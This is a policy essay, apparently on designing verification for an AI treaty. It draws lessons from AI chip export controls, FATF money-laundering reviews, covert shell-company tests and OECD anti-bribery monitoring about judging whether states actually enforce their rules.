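Since October 2022 the United States has also required licences for the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. Nobody knows how many chips have reached Chinese buyers illegally. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. Scher and Thiergart worried about clusters of 5,000 chips. The low figure would fill two such clusters and the median would fill 28, so B could judge American supervision very differently depending on the true number.

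Singapore's best-known case began much as the Toshiba case had. The police acted on an anonymous tip, according to the law minister, K. Shanmugam, and in February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that probably contained restricted Nvidia chips. Shanmugam said the servers were worth about $390 million. Prosecutors accused the men of lying to the suppliers about who would receive the servers, not of breaking an American export rule. Singapore does not consider itself obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral controls, but it objects when companies use deception in Singapore to evade them.

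That legal difference affects how outsiders should read Singapore's record, because a state can hardly fail to enforce a rule it never adopted. The Bureau of Industry and Security complains in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* that some of its partners' controls, especially on chipmaking equipment, still do not match its own. A treaty with common rules would remove the excuse that a state had no such rule, and make the comparison fairer.

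Malaysia responded in July 2025 by requiring a permit for the export or transit of advanced American AI chips, with 30 days' notice to the authorities. Bloomberg had reported earlier that month that Washington was considering restrictions on chip sales to Malaysia. The timing suggests that American pressure mattered, as it had in Japan, though Malaysian officials may already have been planning the permit. B would now want to know how many permits Malaysia has refused and whether its officers have stopped any shipments.

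In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. On the same day, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The defendants had still broken the law, because they had no licence. But a government can reduce future smuggling cases by making the trade legal, and an observer who tracked only prosecutions might mistake the drop for better compliance.

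The newest American rule concerns who uses the chips. Since 19 November 2026, it has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese companies can rent computing power from data centres in other countries without importing anything, so an end-use check might find every chip where it should be. The American government's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 had already called for stronger enforcement against the diversion of AI compute, as the law firm Miller & Chevalier notes.

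Checking compliance with this rule will require different evidence, because a visitor can count chips in an afternoon but cannot tell from the hardware who the customers are. Inspectors would need contracts, payment records and usage logs, which the data centre's operator keeps. Unless the host government or some technical check could confirm those records, inspectors would again depend on paperwork, much as MITI did in 1981. After less than three weeks, there is no useful evidence about the rule's effect.

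### Two ways to grade export controls

B can learn a lot about one government from a single case, but it may want to compare many governments. The United Nations has collected material for this since 2004, when the Security Council passed resolution 1540. The resolution obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state groups, partly by controlling exports of related materials. A committee of the Council records each state's measures in a standard matrix, drawn mainly from the state's own reports and other official documents. The resolution does not cover AI chips, but an AI treaty body could easily copy the method.

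B would have learned very little about Japan in 1986 from a matrix of this kind. Japan had a licensing authority, a control list and criminal penalties, so all of those boxes would have been filled. An entry under "enforcement" may show only that a penalty exists. The committee does not present the matrices as a measure of compliance, and they are more useful for finding states that lack a law and might welcome help drafting one.

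The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, uses a more ambitious measure, the Peddling Peril Index, to rank about 200 countries and territories on their controls over strategic trade. The index scores legislation, international commitments, the ability to monitor trade, efforts against the financing of weapons programmes, and the adequacy of enforcement. A country with excellent laws that its officials do little to enforce should therefore score worse than it would in a simple count of laws.

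Such an index might not have raised the alarm about Japan before the scandal. The Nomos Corporation wrote that the Japanese system had worked "without major controversy for over three decades". An assessor in 1986 could have read that lack of controversy as a sign of good compliance or of little interest in catching violators. After the scandal, the same assessor would have had a raid, a trial and a new law to score. Public evidence of enforcement tends to appear after a failure, so an index built on it may raise a country's grade just when a failure has revealed how badly its controls worked.

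### Many prosecutions, or few?

Any index that scores enforcement has to decide how to interpret the number of prosecutions, because states that enforce their rules at very different rates can report the same total. Suppose exporters in state A break the rules 1,000 times a year and A prosecutes 2 per cent of the violations, while exporters in state B break them 40 times and B prosecutes half. Both states report 20 prosecutions, although B is 25 times as likely to prosecute a violation.

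B can better estimate what share of violations A detects if it has its own information. Suppose B's intelligence service finds ten illegal exports from A without A's help, then asks A for a list of the cases it already knew about. If seven of the ten are on the list, A probably detects about 70 per cent of such violations. If none are, A is missing most of them. The estimate would be too high if some violations were so easy to spot that both governments found them, and ten cases is a small sample. A would also have to hand over its list before seeing B's, because otherwise it could add the missing cases.

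Japan did badly by this test in the 1980s. MITI did not find the Toshiba sale, and it needed an American tip to identify the two trading firms in 1988. Three cases are far too few for an estimate, and they may be unrepresentative because a tip attracts attention precisely when the regulator has missed something. They are still better evidence of MITI's ability to detect violations than the number of convictions is.

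Publishing how violations are discovered is therefore useful, and Japan now does so. Hamamoto summarises the trade ministry's figures for the year to March 2025. Customs officers uncovered 59 per cent of violations by auditing exporters' records after shipment, up from 43 per cent the year before. Companies that had filed a compliance programme with the ministry discovered 61 per cent of their own violations, while customs found 74 per cent of those at companies without one. The ministry does not publish the total number of cases, but B can at least see that most discoveries no longer depend on a disgruntled former employee.

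The ministry issued no export bans or public warnings in any of these cases. Most ended with a report in which the company explained the cause and promised to prevent a repeat. If B had counted only penalties, it would have recorded no enforcement that year, even though the government's customs officers were routinely finding violations.

Only 2 per cent of the causes were intentional violations. This may be because few Japanese exporters now cheat on purpose, but it may also be because an audit of records is best at catching companies that forgot to check whether a product needed a licence. A company like Toshiba Machine would make its records match its story. An AI regulator could produce equally reassuring figures by auditing declared training runs and finding honest mistakes. B would still need evidence from outside the companies' files, such as an insider's report or a partner's intelligence,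 and would learn most from how A responded when that evidence contradicted a leading company.

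## Money-laundering reviews: grading results separately from laws

Governments that fight money laundering (disguising criminal proceeds so that criminals can spend them) let foreign officials come in and grade their work, whereas American officials had to judge Japan's export controls from outside. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body in Paris, sets the standards, which more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to follow. FATF reviews its own members, and nine regional bodies review most other countries by the same method.

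Banks, lawyers, estate agents and other businesses must check who their customers are and report suspicious payments. National supervisors are supposed to make sure they do.

### Two sets of grades

FATF's standard has 40 Recommendations. Reviewers grade how closely a country's laws and institutions match each one, which FATF calls technical compliance. The grades are compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant and non-compliant. These grades mostly cover law, but also some aspects of capacity, such as whether supervisors have the power to inspect a bank.

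Since 2013 reviewers have also graded effectiveness on 11 "Immediate Outcomes", including whether a country understands its risks, whether its supervisors do their job, and whether it investigates and prosecutes money laundering. A country graded "high" needs only minor improvements, one graded "substantial" needs moderate improvements, one graded "moderate" needs major improvements, and one graded "low" needs fundamental improvements. FATF counts only "high" and "substantial" as satisfactory.

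According to FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance*, a country "must demonstrate" that it has an effective framework. In the pulp-mill case, by contrast, Argentina had to prove that Uruguay had been careless, and it failed. Under FATF's method, a government that can't show what its inspections achieved risks a poor grade, even if nobody can prove that it was negligent.

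### From the first documents to the grey list

The review team is drawn from several governments and usually includes specialists in law, financial supervision and policing. They start with the country's laws and its written account of how it applies them. Other governments can comment on the risks the country poses and on how well it answers their requests for help, so the country doesn't control all of the evidence.

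The team then decides which crimes and businesses need the closest attention. It begins with the country's own assessment of its risks, but FATF (2022) tells assessors not to accept it uncritically and to consult other credible sources, preferably several.

The team then visits the country, usually for about two weeks, to interview officials, banks and other businesses. Afterward it drafts a report with proposed grades, and the government and a separate group of reviewers comment on the draft. FATF's plenary, the meeting of all its members, then debates and adopts the report.

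Poor grades can lead to closer monitoring. In the round of reviews that began in 2013, any of these results could trigger it:

- 20 or more Recommendations graded partially compliant or non-compliant
- three or more such grades among six core Recommendations, which include making money laundering a crime and checking customers' identities
- nine or more outcomes graded moderate or low, at least two of them low
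- six or more outcomes graded low

The country then has a year to fix the problems, according to AML Intelligence, a trade publication. If it doesn't, FATF can put it on what is usually called the grey list, formally "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". A listed government commits to an action plan with deadlines, and FATF sends a team to check the work before removing the country from the list. The black list is for the most serious cases, such as North Korea. FATF asks all countries to treat business with a blacklisted state as high-risk and, in the worst cases, to restrict it.

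Countries move on and off the grey list. In February 2026, FATF added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea (FATF, 2026). In June, it removed Algeria and Namibia after visiting them (FATF, 2026).

### What assessors ask about supervision

The third of the 11 outcomes in the 2013 method concerns supervision. Assessors work through six questions, and the supervisor tries to answer each with records and examples:

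| Question | Evidence the supervisor might offer |
|---|---|
| Do licensing checks stop criminals from owning or running firms? | Applications it rejected and unlicensed firms it found |
| Does it know which industries and firms carry the most risk? | Its risk ratings and the dates of its updates |
| Does it watch the riskier firms more closely? | The number, length and depth of inspections at each level of risk |
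| Do firms that break the rules face penalties that deter them? | Breaches, orders, fines and withdrawn licences |
| Has its work changed how firms behave? | Firms that improved after an order or a fine |
| Do firms understand their duties? | Guidance, training and meetings |

B most wants an answer to the fifth question, which is also the hardest to answer with statistics. A supervisor can easily count inspections, but it has to examine a firm again to know whether anything changed. Assessors can also question the firms, and if a bank's staff can't remember its last inspection, that would undermine the supervisor's account.

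A stocktake by FATF (2022) examined 59 of these reviews in detail. It found that 60 per cent of financial supervisors understood the risks well or very well, but only 17 per cent had largely based their supervision on those risks. Among supervisors of lawyers, estate agents and similar professions, the figures were 24 per cent and 3 per cent. Supervisors presumably find it easier to explain the risks to a visiting team than to change which firms they inspect.

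The results for penalties were similar. About 23 per cent of countries in the sample had a wide range of penalties available, but only 7 per cent also used them very effectively. An observer who read only the law would have rated the other 16 per cent just as highly.

### How far results lag behind laws

The stocktake also compared the two sets of grades for all 120 jurisdictions that had completed a review by December 2021:

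| Subject | Satisfactory laws and powers | Satisfactory results |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects, on average | 76% | 21% |
| International co-operation | More than 80% | About half |
| Supervision | 88% for supervisors' powers | 10% |
| Identifying who owns companies | 52% | 9% |

Supervisors in most countries have the powers they need, so gaps in the law don't explain the 10 per cent. A shortage of money explains only part of it. FATF members, which generally have large economies and important banks, did better than the other jurisdictions in the stocktake, but most still fell short. The percentages imply that five of the 29 members had satisfactory supervision, compared with six of the other 91 jurisdictions.

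The stocktake exaggerates the gap somewhat because it compares updated technical grades with effectiveness grades from the original reviews. FATF raises a country's technical grades when the country repairs its laws after a review. For the Recommendation on assessing risk, these updates alone raised the share of satisfactory grades from just over 50 per cent to 75 per cent. Using the original grades for both would narrow the gap, but in supervision the gap is so wide that this would be unlikely to close it.

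Albania illustrates both the gap and the problem with measuring it. Moneyval, the Council of Europe's review body, reported on Albania in December 2018. By May 2023, 37 of the 39 Recommendations that applied to Albania had satisfactory grades, according to a ratings table from FATF (2025). Only two of the 11 outcomes did, while seven were rated moderate and two low.

| | December 2018 | May 2023 |
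|---|---|---|
| Law on supervising financial firms | Partially compliant | Largely compliant |
| Law on supervising other professions | Partially compliant | Largely compliant |
| Supervisors' powers | Largely compliant | Largely compliant |
| Results of supervision | Moderate | Not graded again |

B could tell from the 2023 grades that Albania had improved its laws, but not whether its supervisors had used them. The grades for results were more than four years old by then. They had exactly met the third of FATF's triggers, with nine outcomes graded moderate or low, two of them low. FATF put Albania on the grey list in February 2020 and removed it in October 2023, which suggests that practice had improved too, but the January 2025 table still showed the 2018 grades for results.

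Albanian firms earned a substantial grade for their precautions against money laundering, while their supervisors earned only a moderate one. The firms may have been careful mainly for reasons other than supervision, such as pressure from foreign parent companies.

### What the current round changed

FATF began a new round of reviews in 2024. It plans to review each member every six years, instead of about every ten, and to start with countries that have old reviews, high risks or large financial sectors. Under FATF's procedures (2022), a country has three years to fix the problems reviewers found. If it doesn't, it automatically faces further measures, which can include a public statement of concern.

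Reviewers are also supposed to concentrate on the largest risks. FATF worries that countries could otherwise earn credit in low-risk areas, where it is easier to open investigations and win convictions. An AI regulator could similarly earn credit by inspecting small developers thoroughly and leaving the leading company alone.

The new method also combined the grades for supervisors and those they supervise. One outcome now covers financial firms and their supervisors, and another covers other professions and theirs. This makes it harder for a supervisor to earn a good grade while its firms behave badly. The disadvantage is that the grade is less likely to reveal a case like Albania's, with careful firms and mediocre supervisors.

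The plenary adopted the first two FATF reports of the round, on Belgium and Malaysia, in October 2025, and had adopted reports on Canada and Türkiye by June 2026. A worldwide figure comparable with the 10 per cent will take several more years.

### Posing as a criminal customer

FATF's reviewers arrange their visits with governments in advance. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested one of FATF's rules without telling any government or company.

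The rule concerns shell companies, which have no real business but can hold bank accounts and property. Most have a legal purpose, but criminals can hide behind one if nobody knows who controls it. FATF therefore requires countries to make sure authorities can find the real owner. In practice, that depends largely on whether the agents who set up companies ask their customers for identification. Many countries, including the United States at the time, did not license or regulate these agents.

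In 2010 and 2011 the researchers posed as 21 invented consultants and emailed agents to ask what a company would cost and which documents they would need to provide. They sent 7,466 enquiries to 3,773 agents in 182 countries. No official list of agents existed, so they found them through web searches. Nearly half of the agents were American.

Some emails came from an apparently harmless customer, such as a consultant in Sweden or New Zealand. Others came from customers with obvious warning signs. One type of customer was from a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and worked in government procurement. Another was from a country that people associated with terrorism and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. The researchers assigned the emails to agents at random, so any consistent difference in the replies came from the emails and not from the kind of agent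 who received them.

Two people coded each reply separately. They graded agents as fully compliant if they asked for a certified copy of a passport or similar document, partially compliant if they asked for weaker proof, and non-compliant if they offered a company without any identification. Of the agents who replied, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification and 22 per cent asked for none.

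The researchers then calculated how many agents a customer would have to approach, on average, to get one offer of an anonymous company. This is 1 divided by the share of approaches that produced such an offer. The average was 25.2 in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 7.8 in rich countries belonging to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). A customer would therefore have to approach about three times as many agents in a tax haven as in a rich country. No agent in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered an anonymous company.

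Findley and colleagues argue that enforcing the rule can't be very expensive if poorer countries do it better, so the poor results in rich countries probably reflect unwillingness to supervise rather than inability. The American results support them. Of the agents who replied in the American sample, 41.5 per cent asked for no identification, compared with 16.5 per cent in the international sample. Many of those American agents probably broke no American law, because their government had never required them to ask.

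A determined criminal could still have obtained an anonymous offer in the tax havens. About 4 per cent of approaches there produced one, so someone who emailed 50 agents would have had about an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one, if the agents decided independently. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how states supervise than of how well they keep criminals out.

About half of the international enquiries and 77 per cent of those in the American sample got no reply. This was a possible flaw in the experiment, because an agent might ignore a suspicious customer instead of refusing. So the researchers sent the silent agents a harmless message asking whether they were still in business. More than 90 per cent ignored that too, which suggests that most of them had not been silent because the customer seemed risky.

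The warning signs made little difference. In the international sample, 8.7 per cent of harmless customers got an offer that required no identification, compared with 8.9 per cent of those who looked corrupt and 5.4 per cent of those who looked as if they might finance terrorism. Agents were less likely to demand certified documents from the corrupt-looking customer than from the harmless one.

Telling agents about FATF's rules made no significant difference either. In the American sample, however, mentioning enforcement by the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, cut anonymous offers from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent. These agents evidently paid more attention to their own government than agents elsewhere paid to an international body. This is a reason for a treaty to work through national regulators, even imperfect ones.

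### Laws improved and agents did not

In a later paper, *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) compared the agents' behaviour with an index of financial rules in 61 jurisdictions. Among the jurisdictions with enough replies to compare, those with stricter rules in 2010 tended to have more careful agents. They call the relationship relatively strong, but the index accounted for only about 17 per cent of the variation in behaviour. The most important exception was the United States, where agents behaved far worse than the country's laws would suggest.

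The team repeated the test in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 enquiries. Anonymous offers rose from 8.7 to 10 per cent of all approaches, and full compliance fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent. The two groups of agents were different, so the apparent decline may not be real. But the results showed no improvement, even though the share of satisfactory technical grades worldwide had risen from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in FATF's stocktake.

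The test may have missed the public registers of company owners that Britain and other European countries had set up, because the researchers looked only at whether agents asked for documents. But the registers didn't require proof either, and the British one included an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

The researchers also tested banks by setting up 12 real shell companies and asking about 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries to open accounts for them (ICIJ, *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions*, 2021). An apparent risk of terrorist financing led to more refusals and more unanswered requests, but other differences in risk had little effect, as did the amount of business on offer. In *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman suggest that banks may have followed their usual routines without weighing either the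 danger or the profit.

### What covert tests can and can't do

B could run a test like this on A's companies from its own capital, without visas, inspection rights or records from A's regulator. The companies can't prepare because they don't know they are being tested. This evidence is unusually valuable to a party that suspects A of producing good paperwork but little actual supervision.

The law limits how far such a test can go. The researchers in the first experiment stopped before buying anything, because signing documents in a false name would have been a crime. They therefore measured offers rather than completed sales, and some agents might have asked for a passport later.

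Ethics imposes another limit. The researchers deceived thousands of people who had not agreed to take part. They argued that each reply took only three to five minutes, that no honest method would have worked, and that the public had much to gain. A university ethics board approved the first study. The researchers also destroyed the information that identified individual firms, so that nobody could punish the firms. But a treaty party might want to give A's regulator the names and see what it did with them.

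A government that copied the method would take a diplomatic risk that academics mostly avoid, because A could reasonably object to foreign officials testing its companies undercover. Treaty drafters could reduce this risk by authorising such tests in advance, perhaps through a neutral body.

Covert tests suit markets with many sellers, such as firms that rent out computing power. They would work less well on a handful of frontier developers, who might soon recognise the testers. Testers posing as customers also can't find out what a company trains for its own use.

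### Preparing for the visit

Critics complain that countries prepare for the official reviews, and FATF's own figures support this. Nearly two-thirds of the countries in its sample finished a risk assessment in the year before the visit, and about a third of those finished it in the last six months. For more than half of the countries, it was their first.

Some of this preparation is useful, since it prompts governments to study risks they would not otherwise have studied. Results are also harder to arrange at short notice than documents, so grading results can reveal problems that reviewers would miss if they graded only documents. FATF found that many countries with new risk assessments had not had time to act on them, and that this often led to low effectiveness grades.

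### Politics and the cost of the grey list

Critics also complain that the grades and lists favour powerful states. FATF's members adopt one another's reports, so each has some reason to be lenient with another that will later help decide its own grades. Findley and colleagues see a double standard because large, rich states pressed tax havens to reform while complying less themselves.

However, FATF has sometimes graded its most powerful member harshly. In 2016 it gave the United States the lowest grade for both its law on company ownership and its results, in line with what the covert test had found. The United States stayed off the grey list because most of its other grades were good. FATF raised the legal grade in 2024, after Congress passed a law requiring companies to report their owners. A year later the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so the new grade was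 based on a rule that no longer applied to most of the companies concerned.

The grey list does more harm to countries that depend on foreign money. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, covered 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. It estimated that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki had earlier studied records of international bank payments and found that a listed country received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad, with no change in the number it sent.

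These estimates are uncertain, because a country with weak controls may be losing investors for other reasons, and statistical adjustments can't account for all of them. But even a much smaller loss would be serious for a poor country. It would also fall on importers and families who had nothing to do with the supervisors' failures.

In 2024 FATF changed its criteria to focus on its own members, high-income countries, and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets. It will normally leave the least developed countries alone unless they pose a significant risk. This is fairer, but a poor grade now has fewer consequences in some of the places where supervision is weakest.

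The cost of being listed is also part of why the list works. By 2022 FATF had publicly identified more than 80 jurisdictions, and over 60 of them had made enough changes to leave the process. Without that cost, fewer governments would probably have acted. An AI treaty that copied the list would have to accept the same trade-off, and the threat of listing would be weakest against states with large economies and AI companies of their own.

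### Whether any of it reduces crime

Nobody knows how much money criminals launder, so nobody can say with confidence whether the amount has fallen. Some of the harshest judgements come from FATF itself. In 2019 David Lewis, then its executive secretary, said there was "a 100% failure rate" on the precautions expected of banks. In 2021 Marcus Pleyer, then its president, complained that most supervisors and compliance officers checked that firms had filled in forms correctly but didn't focus on the real risks.

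FATF's defenders can reply that the effectiveness grades have a more modest purpose. Reviewers assess whether supervisors and firms do things that ought to make laundering harder, which they can observe, rather than the total amount of crime. That is close to what a treaty party needs to know about another state's supervision of its companies. But reviewers could give a good grade to a system that barely hinders criminals, and they would need independent evidence, such as a covert test, to detect the problem.

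## The anti-bribery convention: checking that states prosecute their own companies

Governments may be more tolerant of companies that bribe foreign officials than of money launderers in their banks, because a large export order won by bribery brings jobs and tax revenue home and most of the harm falls on another country. The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, in force since 1999, obliges its 46 parties to make such bribery a crime. The parties then have to check whether each of them prosecutes its own companies for it.

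As an example with invented numbers, suppose companies from countries A and B compete for foreign contracts worth 100 a year. If both governments prosecute bribery, each country's companies win 50. If only A stops prosecuting, its companies pay 10 in bribes and win 90, so they keep 80 and B's companies get 10. If both stop, each country's companies win 50 but pay 10 in bribes, so they keep 40. A gains by stopping whatever B does, and so does B, but both are worse off than if both had kept prosecuting. A government deciding whether to let its leading AI company exceed a treaty limit would face similar incentives.

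The United States was once the only country that policed its own companies' bribery abroad. It pressed for a treaty so that its companies would no longer be at a disadvantage for refusing to pay bribes. In *Designing Phase 5 of the OECD anti-bribery monitoring cycle* (2026), Bonucci, a former OECD director for legal affairs, and Daniel describe fair competition as a collective good that survives only if each party polices its own companies.

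### A rule about reasons

Article 5 of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention leaves investigation and prosecution to each party's own rules, so prosecutors can still drop a case because the evidence is weak. But they may not be influenced by "national economic interest", the possible effect on relations with another state, or the identity of the people or companies involved.

This is hard to verify because it concerns motives. B can see that A has dropped a case, but A can always say the evidence was too weak. Often that will be true, since bribes tend to pass through middlemen and bank accounts in several countries.

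### How the parties review one another

The Working Group on Bribery, made up of representatives of all the parties, reviews each country in phases. Phase 1 covers the country's laws, and Phase 2 covers the institutions that apply them. Phase 3 concentrates on enforcement. Phase 4 also concentrates on enforcement, but with questions adapted to the country. None of the phases is designed to measure whether companies pay fewer bribes.

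Examiners from two other parties conduct each review, with help from the OECD's staff. They send the government a questionnaire and do their own research. The OECD also publishes a call for written submissions and invites companies and campaign groups to meet the examiners when they visit. Lawyers, academics and journalists usually take part too. These meetings can reveal things that the government's documents would not. A journalist who exposed a bribe can tell the examiners whether the police ever got in touch, and a defence lawyer knows whether companies worry about prosecutors.

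Some of these people risk retaliation for describing their government's failures. Bonucci and Daniel suggest that those at risk send information through an established body, such as a bar association, which could pass it on before each Working Group meeting.

The country under review can comment on its report but can't veto it, a rule that the OECD's page *Working Group on Bribery* calls "consensus minus one". The OECD publishes the report. After a poor report, the Working Group can demand further reports, write to ministers, send a mission to meet them, repeat the evaluation or issue a public statement. It can also warn businesses elsewhere to take more care when dealing with the country's companies, according to OECD training slides. Such a warning would give those companies a reason to lobby for better enforcement.

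The OECD suspended Russia from the Working Group in 2022 over its invasion of Ukraine, but kept monitoring Russia. An AI treaty might also need to provide for monitoring suspended states, because its parties would have the most reason to check on a state after relations had broken down.

### Britain ends the BAE investigation

In 2004 Britain's Serious Fraud Office began investigating payments linked to military aircraft that BAE Systems, the country's largest arms maker, had sold to Saudi Arabia. Britain also hoped to sell the Saudis a new fighter, the Typhoon. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, described what happened next in *R (Corner House Research) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2008).

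In 2005 BAE told the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, that the investigation would harm relations with Saudi Arabia and could cost Britain the Typhoon order. Article 5 rules out both considerations, and the investigation continued. After the investigators sought Swiss bank records in 2006, Saudi representatives threatened to end both the Typhoon negotiations and co-operation against terrorism, and the British ambassador told Robert Wardle, the office's director, that British lives were at risk.

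Wardle ended the investigation on 14 December 2006. His office said he had acted to protect national and international security, and had given no weight to commercial or national economic interests. Saudi Arabia ordered 72 Typhoons in September 2007.

Article 5 does not mention national security. The government argued that saving lives was different from preserving good relations with a foreign state. But the danger came from how the Saudi government might react, so it is hard to separate the two aims. If a threat of this kind is enough to justify dropping a case, any government that shares useful intelligence can protect the companies that bribe its officials. Wardle may well have been sincere, but B could not have confirmed this from outside, because the security argument and the economic one both favoured dropping the case.

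Two campaign groups, Corner House Research and Campaign Against Arms Trade, challenged the decision in court. In April 2008 the High Court ruled that Wardle had acted unlawfully by giving in to a threat. In July the House of Lords unanimously reversed that ruling, holding that the decision was within Wardle's discretion. The judges did not settle how Article 5 applied to national security. Wardle had said that he would have made the same decision even if he had thought it broke the Convention.

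The lawsuit failed, but it revealed dates, correspondence and the ambassador's warning, which no government would have put in an annual declaration. B could not count on getting such evidence from a country where campaigners can't sue or where the courts sit in secret. A treaty could instead require each party to report every investigation it abandons, who made the decision and why.

The Working Group voiced serious concerns in January 2007 and then ordered an extra review. In its October 2008 report, the group criticised Britain's outdated bribery laws and warned that they might lead business partners and development banks to scrutinise British companies more closely. Parliament passed the Bribery Act in April 2010. Under the act, a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The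 act also moved the power to approve these prosecutions from the Attorney General, who is a minister, to the heads of the prosecuting authorities.

The Working Group's pressure probably helped change British bribery law, but reformers in Britain had been proposing new laws since the 1990s. Mark Pieth, who chaired the Working Group at the time, credits it with more influence. At an event in January 2026, he cited Britain and Sweden as countries that it had forced to reverse politically motivated decisions to drop cases, according to the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Transcript and Summary of Webinar on Challenges Facing the OECD Antibribery Convention* (2026). But the Serious Fraud Office never reopened the Saudi investigation of BAE, and the House of Lords ruling would still let a prosecutor drop a similar case.

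### The American pause

Britain had denied acting for economic reasons. On 10 February 2025, President Trump cited economic reasons for pausing enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials. His executive order was titled "Pausing Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement to Further American Economic and National Security". *Trump pauses enforcement of foreign bribery law* (Weiss, 2025) reported that the order cited harm to American competitiveness.

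The order set a 180-day pause while the Justice Department reviewed its policy. Five days earlier, Pamela Bondi, the US Attorney General, had told the department's foreign-bribery prosecutors to prioritise bribes that help cartels and international criminal organisations, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. An ordinary bribe for an export contract would rarely fit that description. British campaigners said the pause probably breached the Convention, according to MLex's *US fraud law pause may breach OECD bribery convention, UK campaigners say* (2025).

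Enforcement resumed in June 2025 under new guidelines. JD Supra's *DOJ resumes FCPA enforcement with new guidelines* explains that the guidelines direct prosecutors to consider whether the bribery harmed American companies or individuals and whether a prosecution would advance national security, which they link to American companies "gaining strategic business advantages" abroad. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for June 2025* (2025) notes that the Justice Department had not generally weighed economic or security interests before, and contrasts the change with Article 5.

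The guidelines are partly defensible, because every prosecutor has to choose between cases and Article 5 still does not mention national security, just as in 2006. But harm to American companies is close to the "national economic interest" that Article 5 bars prosecutors from considering. An American company that uses a bribe to beat other American firms could still meet the guidelines' test. Prosecutors have less reason to act if it beats only foreign rivals, and those are the cases that other parties most need the United States to bring.

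American courts have kept convicting individuals. In November 2025 a judge sentenced Aldo Nestor Marchena to seven years in prison for his part in a bribery scheme, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for December 2025*. In October 2026 Jald Jensen, a former sales manager at the aircraft-maintenance company BizJet, pleaded guilty to conspiring to bribe officials in Latin America. But his case is old. According to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026), BizJet settled in 2012, the department announced charges against Jensen in 2013, and police in Panama caught him only in May 2026. B can therefore learn almost nothing from his conviction about whether American prosecutors are opening new investigations.

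American enforcement against companies has not stopped. In March 2026 the United States and France announced a joint settlement with a medical device company, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for March 2026* (2026). But Bonucci and Daniel wrote in August 2026 that the United States had visibly reduced its caseload and its engagement with the Working Group.

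The law remains in force. Prosecutors have five years to bring a bribery charge, according to Chambers' *Anti-Corruption 2026*, so a bribe paid in the month of the pause could still lead to charges in early 2030, a year after the next president takes office. Danielle Goudriaan, another former chair of the Working Group, said at the January event that companies she advises were keeping their precautions because they expected the change to be temporary. Her clients may be more careful than most. Still, companies can keep obeying a rule for some time after a government starts enforcing it less, so B might not see the effects of weaker supervision for years.

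### What the Working Group did about it

The Working Group met a month after the order. The OECD's *Public Summary Record* (2025) allows a comparison with how it treated other countries at the same meeting:

| Country | What concerned the Working Group | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | Many recommendations not carried out | A letter to the justice minister and yearly reports on enforcement |
| Norway | Limited progress on important reforms | A letter to the justice minister and another report in 2027 |
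| Denmark | Late reports and little engagement | An invitation to its ambassador to attend the next meeting |
| Peru | The independence of prosecutors, and changes to the law | A written update, after a high-level mission in January |
| United States | The pause in enforcement | An oral update, concerns from other parties, and an invitation to report back in June |

The United States got the mildest response, although its action was more serious than filing a report late. This doesn't prove favouritism, because the order was only a month old, whereas Spain had received its recommendations in 2022, and the Working Group could reasonably wait for the result of the American review.

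The Working Group's timetable was part of the problem, since it had adopted its last full review of the United States in October 2020 and a follow-up in October 2022. The 2020 review praised American enforcement (Larson, *OECD Working Group Commends U.S. Efforts to Improve FCPA Enforcement*). Phase 5 is still being designed, and Bonucci and Daniel want the intensity of each review to depend on what the country is doing now. If it depended on past performance, a country with a good record would get a lighter review just as it began to enforce less.

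### Sixteen parties with no sanctions

By the end of 2024, the parties had sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies for foreign bribery through criminal proceedings, and had imposed another 201 sanctions through civil or administrative proceedings. But 16 of the 46 parties had never reported a sanction of any kind. These figures come from the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting international corruption* (2026), which also shows that new criminal sanctions against individuals fell from about 30 a year before 2022 to about 22 a year afterwards, a decline that began before the American pause.

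A small country with few exporters might have had nobody to prosecute, but this is unlikely to explain all 16. The totals are also cumulative, so they don't show when enforcement declines. A party with 100 past sanctions would still have 100 in ten years if it stopped enforcing its law tomorrow. Participants in the Working Group's 2026 consultation asked for figures by year, which would show the decline sooner.

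Governments supply these statistics themselves, so the Working Group also needs evidence of cases that a government ignored. Its staff keep a list of bribery allegations, known as the Matrix, drawn from press reports and other public sources. Examiners can ask what a government did about each allegation against its companies. A long list of uninvestigated allegations is much better evidence of a failure to enforce than a low number of convictions.

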